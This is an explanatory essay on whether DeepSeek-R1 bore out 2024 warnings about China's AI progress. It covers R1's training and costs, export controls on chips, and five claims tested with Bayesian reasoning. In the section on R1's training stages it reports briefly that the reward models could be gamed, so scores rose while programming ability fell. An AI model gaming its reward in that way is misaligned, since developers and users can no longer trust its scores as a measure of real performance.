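# Did DeepSeek-R1 vindicate the warnings about China made in 2024?

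## What DeepSeek released in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 (R1) is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. The best-known reasoning model at the time was o1, from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics, science and programming. It cost users about a twenty-seventh as much as o1, and anyone could download it. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 17% in a day. President Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

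People who had warned about Chinese AI in 2024 took R1 as proof that they had been right. Critics of American export controls, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, took it as proof that the controls were futile. Whether either conclusion was justified depends on what DeepSeek built, which chips it used, and how much it spent.

DeepSeek was young but had money and equipment behind it. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that it began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Such firms often run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes part of DeepSeek's success to this practice in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the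 Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

### The sequence of releases

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but the company did not publish the method in any technical detail. Ball recalls that many observers assumed foreign competitors were years behind.

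Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems. *Reasoning Revealed* reported at the time that the model was available only as a chat service, with a limit of 50 messages a day. Users could not yet download the model, but they could read its intermediate steps, which OpenAI hid for o1-preview.

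On 26 December DeepSeek (2024) released V3, a general-purpose model that answers without first writing a long preamble, along with a technical report. R1 followed on 20 January under the permissive MIT licence, together with six smaller models. Both V3 and R1 are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run their parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. DeepSeek also published much of its method, but not its training data.

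DeepSeek had released its phone app on 10 January, and by Monday 27 January it was the top free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. This is only partly a story about R1, although commentators usually tell it as one. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) described the app as running on V3, and users of DeepSeek's chat service reached R1 through a separate mode named DeepThink. The ranking therefore reflects public interest in DeepSeek as a whole, including its free chatbot, and is weak evidence about R1's reasoning.

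### V3, the model underneath

Most of the compute behind R1 went into V3. (Compute means the amount of chip processing used to train or run a model; developers often count it in chip-hours.)

A language model breaks text into tokens, fragments of about a word each, and passes every token through a stack of layers. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 instead uses a mixture of experts, in which many layers contain a large set of small parallel blocks called experts. For each token, a router scores 256 experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. A shared block also processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token, about an eighteenth according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Since the processing needed per token depends mainly on the active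 parameters, V3 has the capacity of a very large model but needs only the computation of a much smaller one.

A known weakness of this design is that the router can keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek's engineers addressed this by adding a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses. After each training step, they lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

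Google had used mixtures of experts for machine translation in 2020, the French company Mistral had released a well-regarded one about a year before V3, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. A brief from the Alan Turing Institute, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough, but concedes that this is easier to see in hindsight. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes further savings. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual ones but take less computing power to process. They also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating instead of pausing to do it.

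V3's main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens of text and produced a base model, V3-Base, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base. To finish the chat version of V3, the engineers used an early model of the R1 family as a teacher, so the influence ran in both directions even though V3 came out first. Training one model on the outputs of another in this way is called distillation. The six small models released with R1 came from the same technique: DeepSeek took existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them on about 800,000 sample answers, most of them R1-style reasoning. (Whether DeepSeek had also distilled from OpenAI's models is a separate dispute.)

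### R1-Zero and the group-relative reward

Before R1, DeepSeek made a more experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes skipping that step. The company gave V3-Base questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, but did not restrict or grade the content of its working. A program compared mathematics answers with the known results and ran code against test cases. A smaller requirement was that the model put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

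The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose the model produces eight answers to one problem, and three are correct. (DeepSeek used sixteen; eight makes the arithmetic shorter.) Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If all eight follow the layout rule, that part of the reward is the same for everyone and drops out. The score, or "advantage", of an answer is

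advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. So each correct answer scores (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about −0.77. The eight scores add up to zero.

The update changes the model's parameters to make the three correct texts more probable and the five wrong ones less so, each in proportion to its score. Because the score applies to the whole text, a false start inside a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many thousands of questions, the habits that tend to precede correct answers become more common. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much it can gain by shifting the probability of any single answer in one step. It also penalises the model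 for drifting far from a reference copy of itself, which the engineers replaced every 400 steps.

If one answer out of eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and the seven failures about −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them, so the useful questions are those it gets right some of the time. The older standard method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary, which saves a good deal of memory and processing.

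Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model began to review its own reasoning, although this training included no examples of doing so.

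That result was the paper's main scientific news. Reinforcement learning drew out an ability that the base model already partly had. V3-Base's training text had included a great deal of mathematics and code, some of it with worked reasoning, and Guo and colleagues say this let the model produce plausible candidate solutions for the rewards to select among.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and ordinary conversation. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and added training stages before and after the same kind of reinforcement learning.

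The engineers first collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the raw versions, a program discarded the wrong ones, and V3 and human annotators rewrote the rest in a more natural style. After training V3-Base on these examples, the team again ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, this time with an added reward for staying in one language. They then used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and trained on the combined set. The last round of reinforcement learning added reward models, which rate how helpful or harmless an answer is. Reward models can give bad answers high scores, and when the team used them for too long, rewards rose while performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used them only for the final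 400 of 1,700 steps.

R1's additional training stages barely improved its mathematics. It scored 79.8% on the AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%, and it did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The gains were in usability. The score rose from 46.6% to 83.3% on a test of following precise instructions, and from 24.7% to 87.6% on a test of how often a judge prefers the model's replies. The reasoning that drew worldwide attention came from the cheap and simple part of the training recipe, which DeepSeek had now published for anyone to copy.

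### Scores and prices beside o1

The table sets R1 beside the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, using the figures that Guo and colleagues report.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
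| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 scored about the same on mathematics and contest programming. The 0.6-point gap on AIME, a thirty-problem exam, is less than a fifth of one problem. o1 was ahead on science and on one of the two practical programming tests, and well ahead on factual recall. The claim that R1 "matched o1" is fair for subjects where a program can check the answer, which are the subjects DeepSeek trained on, but it overstates R1's overall performance. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

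DeepSeek ran the R1 tests itself but took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. The figures in OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) agree with the table. R1 could have been trained on the AIME questions, since V3-Base's training text ran to July 2024 and the exam took place early that year. The engineers removed text that overlapped with the tests, but admit that their filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1 scored 78.8% on it, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 10.8%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted for style.

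DeepSeek (2025) charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *o1* lists prices of $15 and $60, about 27 times as much, and VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI* quoted the same OpenAI prices at launch. This ratio compares prices, and OpenAI's costs may have been far below what it charged. It also compares prices per token, and reasoning models differ in how many tokens they use on a task. But DeepSeek could not easily have raised its price much. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga (2026) points out that once the weights were public, any firm could rent chips and offer the same model, so the cost of renting chips limited the price.

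### The $5.576 million

The best-known number in the affair is $5,576,000, the estimated cost of training V3, which DeepSeek published almost four weeks before R1 came out. The main training run took 2,664,000 hours of processing on Nvidia's H800 chips, an extension to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final assistant training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2,788,000 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

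The hours are plausible. DeepSeek reports a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and 2,664,000 hours spread over 2,048 chips is about 54 days, which fits its statement that the main run took less than two months. The dollar figure is notional, since the company used its own cluster and assumed a market rate of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also says that the total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers test one design choice at a time. Ball adds that it leaves out the cost of the chips, the data centre and the staff. So $5.576 million is roughly what somebody who already knew how to train the model would pay to rent the machines and train it once. It is not the total DeepSeek spent on developing the model, and the company never claimed that it was.

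There was no cost figure for R1 itself in January 2025, but the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, includes one. The R1-Zero run took 101,000 H800 hours, R1's own run took 41,000, and creating the training samples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours come to $294,000. That total includes R1-Zero and the samples, although people often quote it as the cost of R1's reinforcement learning; R1's own run accounts for $82,000. The total leaves out V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. Because it counts only H800 hours, it also leaves out preliminary experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. Adding the $294,000 to V3's total gives about $5.87 million for the final runs behind V3 and R1 together.

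Taboga compares V3's cost with Stanford University's estimates for American models: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. By those estimates, Llama cost about thirty times as much as V3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), compared chip-hours instead. Llama used 30.8 million and V3 used 2.8 million, a ratio of eleven. The two ratios differ because Stanford's figure works out at about $5.50 per chip-hour for Llama, a higher price than the one behind V3's figure. The ratio of eleven is safer, and it still represents a large saving for a model that did better than Llama on DeepSeek's tests.

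### The chips, and what Nvidia could sell to China

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so it matters both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours (its interconnect speed). Nvidia's H100, which American laboratories were using at the time, was strong on both. The first American controls, of 7 October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded a set threshold on both measures, so Nvidia complied by slowing the interconnect and keeping the processing power. It turned the older A100 into the A800 by blowing a few electrical fuses built into the chip, and the H100 into the H800 with a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not issue new rules, which also barred the A800 and H800, until October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less processing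 power than the H100 but large, fast memory, which suits it better to running models than to training them.

| Period | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Barred | Lawful | Not yet made |
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Barred | Barred | Lawful, on sale from 2024 |

The United States introduced two more rounds of export controls just before R1's release. In December 2024 it restricted more chipmaking tools and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its "diffusion framework", a set of rules on the use of advanced chips around the world. Neither had made it illegal to sell the H20 to China when R1 was released, and both came too late to affect V3's training.

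If DeepSeek or its parent bought its H800s in the year when Nvidia could sell them, then V3 and R1 were trained on lawfully purchased chips nearly as good as the best available. The company would have had strong reason to keep quiet about any H100s, and its total stock of chips is disputed, though surely larger than the 2,048 in that one cluster. However, there is evidence beyond DeepSeek's word that it used H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of V3's engineering tricks work around a slow interconnect, which a laboratory full of H100s would have had much less reason to do.

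## What was claimed about China in 2024, and what would bear it out

By its own account, DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Whether this bore out the warnings of 2024 depends on what people had predicted, and they had predicted several different things. Five claims cover most of it:

- the catch-up claim: Chinese laboratories were close behind American ones, or soon would be;
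- the chip claim: denying China advanced chips would keep its AI well behind;
- the copying claim: Chinese laboratories advance mainly by taking American work;
- the state-race claim: the Chinese government is driving a national race to the most advanced AI, or soon will be;
- the stakes claim: whichever country leads in advanced AI gains decisive power over the others.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. China could catch up without copying, for example, or copy without the government encouraging it. A single event can also support one claim and count against another.

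### Where the claims appeared

Together, four American texts contain all five claims. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work as well as a person, could arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would follow soon after. He also had a financial interest in the forecast. Kannegieter (2024) noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

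On 25 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an article in the Washington Post describing a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, with "no third option". He wrote that the United States was ahead, but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to "catch up and ultimately overtake us" (quoted in Ma, 2024). As evidence he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 (reproduced in OODA Loop, 2024). He warned that such governments would use a lead to force companies to hand over user data and to build new cyberweapons (quoted in Axios, 2024). He asked for better protection against the theft of model weights, clearer export controls, and far more data centres and power plants, from which his own company stood to gain.

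In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a mostly hopeful essay about what AI could do for health and prosperity. In a darker section on peace, he wrote that he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, though he would have settled for a temporary advantage. His "current guess" at how to do it was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition would build AI quickly and stay ahead by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips". The coalition would turn its lead into military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that took its side.

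The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members of the commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, voted for the report, which came out on 19 November. The commission wanted AI and data-centre companies to get multiyear government contracts and a "DX Rating" for their supplies, a Pentagon priority mark that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told the Reuters reporters Martina and Tong (2024) that the reason was that China was already racing.

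| Claim | Speaker and date | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Altman, July 2024 | "catch up and ultimately overtake us" |
| Chip | Amodei, October 2024 | "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips" |
| Copying | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms" |
| State race | Helberg, November 2024 | "China is racing towards AGI" |
| Stakes | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" |

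None of the four texts said that Chinese models were as good as American ones. Altman and Aschenbrenner both wrote that the United States was ahead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success". The texts forecast that the American lead would not last by itself, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, moved towards that view late in the year.

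### Aschenbrenner's chapter on China

Altman's article is too short and general to check in much detail. Aschenbrenner gave the subject a whole chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, with prices, quantities and footnotes.

He started by judging China's language models "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs". His example was Yi-Large, a Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in public voting more than a year after GPT-4's release. He thought many Chinese models were copies of American open releases. An earlier Yi model had almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, and the code for Alibaba's Qwen models often cited Mistral. Mistral is French, so the Qwen example is odd evidence of dependence on America. He added that Chinese researchers did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

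Aschenbrenner wrote that all this would change "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. He then set out how China could compete.

China would need chips, and Aschenbrenner thought people were complacent to believe that export controls had "neutered" it, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made, cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100. Nvidia's H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Huawei's chip therefore cost two to two and a half times as much as an H100 for the same performance. Aschenbrenner put it at roughly two to three times.

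He thought China could bear that, since making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. By his figures, manufacturing, memory and packaging come to less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors make up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If those manufacturing costs tripled, the data centre would cost less than a quarter more. He admitted that quantity was the weak point. Nobody outside China knew how many 7-nanometre chips SMIC could make, and he offered only "a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years.

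China would also need electricity, which he expected to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. The biggest cluster he envisaged would cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown.

Aschenbrenner thought algorithms were the harder problem for China. He credited them with at least half of AI progress and expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default. Within a few years, their lead might be as much of an advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought China could steal the algorithms. American laboratories were so badly protected, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in the essay's overview, that they were "handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP on a silver platter". He expected the decisive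 secrets to leak within 12 to 24 months and wanted the laboratories locked down before then. It would be worse still if a spy took the finished weights, because China would not even have to train a model.

One objection is that stolen methods are useless to people without the practical skill to apply them. Aschenbrenner answered it in a footnote by distinguishing that skill from the recipe (which architecture to use, how to divide the computing budget). Engineers learn to run a large training job only by doing it, and Chinese engineers had already shown they could. One person could explain the recipe to another in an hour's call.

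R1 fits parts of the chapter's forecast well. DeepSeek's engineers clearly could run a large training job. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) also credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing the kind of model R1 was, because he argued in June 2024 that letting a model work on a problem for much longer would bring a jump in ability, and o1-preview appeared three months later. Other parts fit badly. R1 came from a hedge fund's offshoot with a cluster of about two thousand chips, so DeepSeek had not outbuilt its Western rivals. R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview, whereas Yi-Large had appeared more than a year after GPT-4. If Western laboratories were well ahead in algorithms by default, the gap should not have been that short unless DeepSeek had taken the algorithms from them. How well the chapter holds up as a forecast therefore depends a good deal on whether DeepSeek did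 so.

Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this his one clear error, because by mid-2026 open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. A reader objected that the gap was still large enough to count as a moat, and the scorecard's author conceded that the margin was not huge. R1 was an early sign of the error because it was an open-weight model that performed close to o1.

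The chapter's separate argument about stakes begins with the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner attributed the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argued that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI would be worth as much as the lead of decades in Iraq. Such a lead, he argued, might even let a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. If AI improved itself very fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

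He also concluded from this that the United States could take six months to make sure it could control its systems if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead was only two months. He thought a treaty would not help because either side could break out of it too quickly.

This claim depends on whether automated research would speed up weapons development by that much, and whether factories and armies could keep pace. R1 provides no evidence on either question.

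### Who doubted the threat at the time

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published his objections on the day the commission reported. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* he pointed out that AGI came up only a handful of times in 793 pages, always where the commission urged the United States to build it. The report contained no evidence for Helberg's statement that China was racing. China's 2017 plan, the source of the often-quoted aim to lead the world by 2030, set a target of a trillion-yuan AI industry. Lovely found this only slightly above market analysts' forecasts at the time, and far from a plan for AGI. He compared the commission's warning with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. It turned out that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and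 the United States had dozens.

Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing. A commenter named Seth replied that a plan from 2017 was nearly worthless as a guide to private thinking in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their mind about AI since then. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. That is a reasonable argument, but he also complained that the commission's staff were careless and knew little about AI, noting that they wrote several times of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. If he was right about the staff, their failure to find evidence is less convincing, because they were more likely to miss it.

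Seth also doubted that China was racing yet, and feared that American talk of a race would start one. This makes the state-race claim harder to check later. If Beijing began a crash programme in 2025 because Washington had called for one, Helberg's statement would look right in hindsight, even though it would have been wrong in November 2024.

Even some who took AI seriously played down the recommendation. According to the newsletter Transformer, Dean Ball thought the Manhattan Project line read more like a bid for attention than a worked-out policy.

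Other critics disputed the claim about the stakes. In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter warned against selling "false existential stakes" to national security officials, who might then justify almost anything in order to win. He was thinking of the domino theory, the Cold War fear that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. But he thought the stakes were false largely because he expected AGI to be far off, and he expected that largely because he believed language models could not reason. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Reasoning models have since made that part of his case out of date, although his warning about what frightened officials might do does not depend on it.

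The physicist Max Tegmark accepted that AGI might be near but rejected Amodei's plan. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. He objected to the idea of racing, so a strong Chinese model would not by itself have refuted his argument.

### How the catch-up and chip claims conflict

Several people who warned that China was catching up also wanted to keep chips from it. Altman asked for both vigilance and export controls. Aschenbrenner called the controls "an incredibly prescient move" in the same chapter where he argued that they had not stopped China. The two positions are in tension, because the closer Chinese laboratories are to catching up, the less the controls seem to have done.

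Gina Raimondo, who ran the export controls as commerce secretary, defended them in April 2024 but had begun to play them down by December. Huawei had launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while she was visiting China in 2023. In CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), she cited the chip as proof that "the export controls are working", because it was years behind American ones. She later told Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", and ranked federal spending on the American chip industry above export controls. Asia Times reports that she also called the controls mere "speed bumps".

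Her argument in April was at least testable, since a Huawei chip as good as Nvidia's best would have refuted it. But it was weak, because Chinese chips were already years behind before the controls began. To credit the controls, she needed an estimate of how far behind the chips would have been without them.

If the catch-up claim means that Chinese models trailed American ones by six months or less in January 2025, and the chip claim means that the controls were holding them at least two years behind on that date, the two claims cannot both be true. Any event that makes one more probable makes the other less probable, so R1 could not vindicate both claims in this form.

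There are ways to hold consistently both that China was close behind and that the chip controls work, but each has a drawback. One is to give the claims different dates, with China close in 2025 and falling behind later as its stock of good chips ages. That is a real prediction, but R1 cannot confirm it, because the controls were not yet expected to have made China fall behind when R1 was released. Another is to argue that China would have been closer still without the controls. This may well be right, but the case for it rests on what Chinese laboratories could have done with more chips, and R1's closeness to o1 does not support it. Aschenbrenner argued that the controls work but that China gets round them by stealing algorithms that make each chip go further, which depends on the theft having happened.

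### Four tests

An event vindicates a claim if it gives the claim support that the claim would not have had if it were false. Four questions help to decide whether R1 did this:

1. Did the claim come first?
2. Could it have failed?
3. Was R1 more likely if the claim was true than if it was false?
4. Did R1 come about by the route that the claim described?

The reason for asking whether a prediction came before the evidence is less obvious than it seems. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. Chemists found two of them, gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879, and these discoveries impressed them more than the table's fit with the sixty or so elements already known. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation, and they disagree about why it should count for less than prediction. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that it should not,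 because the theory and the facts, and therefore the support, are the same whichever came first.

Peter Lipton, and later Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, gave the most useful reply. Someone who already knows the facts can adjust a theory until it fits them, and a theory with enough adjustable parts will fit anything. Someone who writes before the facts are in can't do this, so a prediction made in advance is a sign that the theory wasn't adjusted to fit. If readers can check this directly, a fact known beforehand counts for as much as a predicted one.

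People bend claims about China to fit later events mostly by rewording them. Someone who wrote in 2024 that American leadership was not guaranteed can easily remember writing that China was about to catch up. Psychologists have measured this tendency. Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who were told how an obscure war in Nepal ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. In a companion experiment, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of Richard Nixon's upcoming visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened.

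So the claims should be judged by their original wording, as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* follows this rule and disregards any narrower meaning that would be easier to defend now.

DeepSeek released a preview of R1, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, and Seth wrote that same day that it "indicates that China is not so far behind". The four main texts were all published before then. The commission's came out only a day earlier, but its research had ended on 11 October. Anyone who first adopted the catch-up claim in December was fitting it to evidence already available rather than making a prediction.

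Whether a claim could have failed depends partly on its wording. Altman's remark that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed" is compatible with any Chinese model, good or bad. The commission wrote of China's "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts", and the word "ostensibly" lets a reader count any private company's success as the state's. Aschenbrenner's expectation that Western laboratories would stay well ahead unless someone stole their work is easier to test, because a strong and independently developed Chinese algorithm would contradict it. If nothing could have counted against a claim, citing R1 in its favour is retrofitting. All five claims can be tested if someone specifies in advance what evidence would count.

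| Claim | What would bear it out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Chinese models match American ones after a few months, repeatedly | One quick match, then a growing lag |
| Chip | Chinese laboratories fall well behind, and lack of chips is the cause | They stay close for years on restricted chips |
| Copying | The decisive methods, weights or training data came from American laboratories | Chinese laboratories found the methods themselves |
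| State race | Government money, chips or orders aimed at AGI came before the success | A private company succeeded and officials noticed afterwards |
| Stakes | A country turns a lead in AI into power that others cannot resist | Long leads bring no such power |

The third test asks for a comparison, and people often do only half of it. They observe that R1 is what they would have expected if they were right, without asking how likely it was if they were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses both:

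probability afterwards = (prior × likelihood if true) ÷ (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false)

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose somebody in mid-2024 gave the catch-up claim a 30% chance of being true. Suppose also that a Chinese model as close to o1 as R1 was 60% likely to appear by January 2025 if the claim was true, and 15% likely if it was false. The chance that the claim was true and such a model appeared is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The chance that the claim was false and such a model appeared is 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105. R1 should therefore raise this person's estimate from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.105), or about 63%, which leaves about a 37% chance that the claim is false.

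Two people can both respond correctly to R1 and still disagree, because they started from different probabilities. With the same two likelihoods, someone who began at 10% ends at about 31%, and someone who began at 70% ends at about 90%.

The 15% is the number most open to dispute. The reasoning that made R1 famous came from a fairly cheap and simple stage of training on top of V3. If any competent laboratory could have added that stage once OpenAI had shown that such models were possible, a model like R1 was quite likely to appear even with China well behind in general. Raising the 15% to 40% lowers the result from 63% to 39%. Hindsight also distorts this estimate, because R1 seemed inevitable to many people once it existed, and an event that seems inevitable under every theory is not evidence for any of them.

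If the two likelihoods are equal, the probability does not change. At 60% each, the calculation is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.42), which is 30% again. This applies to the stakes claim, because a Chinese company was about as likely to release R1 whether or not superintelligence will one day bring military dominance. R1 should therefore not change anyone's view of the stakes. It may still have made the subject feel more urgent to people who already believed the stakes claim, because it changed their view of the race by showing them a closer rival.

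The fourth test is needed because a forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Someone who predicts that heavy rain will flood a town has not shown much if the town floods because a dam breaks in a drought. The route can matter a lot, as another example with invented numbers shows. The claim is that China would catch up by stealing American algorithms, again with a prior of 30% and likelihoods of 60% and 15%. Each likelihood can be split by route. If the claim is true, there is a 50% chance of a model like R1 built on stolen algorithms and a 10% chance of one built without them. If it is false, the chances are 2% and 13%.

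Whether R1 supports the claim or counts against it depends on whether DeepSeek used stolen algorithms to make it. Somebody who knows only that R1 exists moves to a probability of 63% for the claim, as before. Learning that DeepSeek used stolen algorithms then raises this to about 91%, while learning that it did not lowers it to about 25%, which is below where they started.

Dubach applies this kind of test to Aschenbrenner and concludes that he was right that American methods would spread to China but wrong about the channel. Dubach says DeepSeek worked from published papers and reverse engineering, whereas Aschenbrenner had predicted stolen weights. This is slightly unfair to Aschenbrenner's chapter, which presents the theft of algorithms as the main danger and the theft of weights as the worse possibility. It also assumes that outsiders would know about a theft. A commenter on *How did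 Leopold do* (2026), another review of the essay's forecasts, doubted that enough evidence about espionage would have come to light by then. Successful spies leave few traces, so the lack of any known theft is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner was wrong about the channel.

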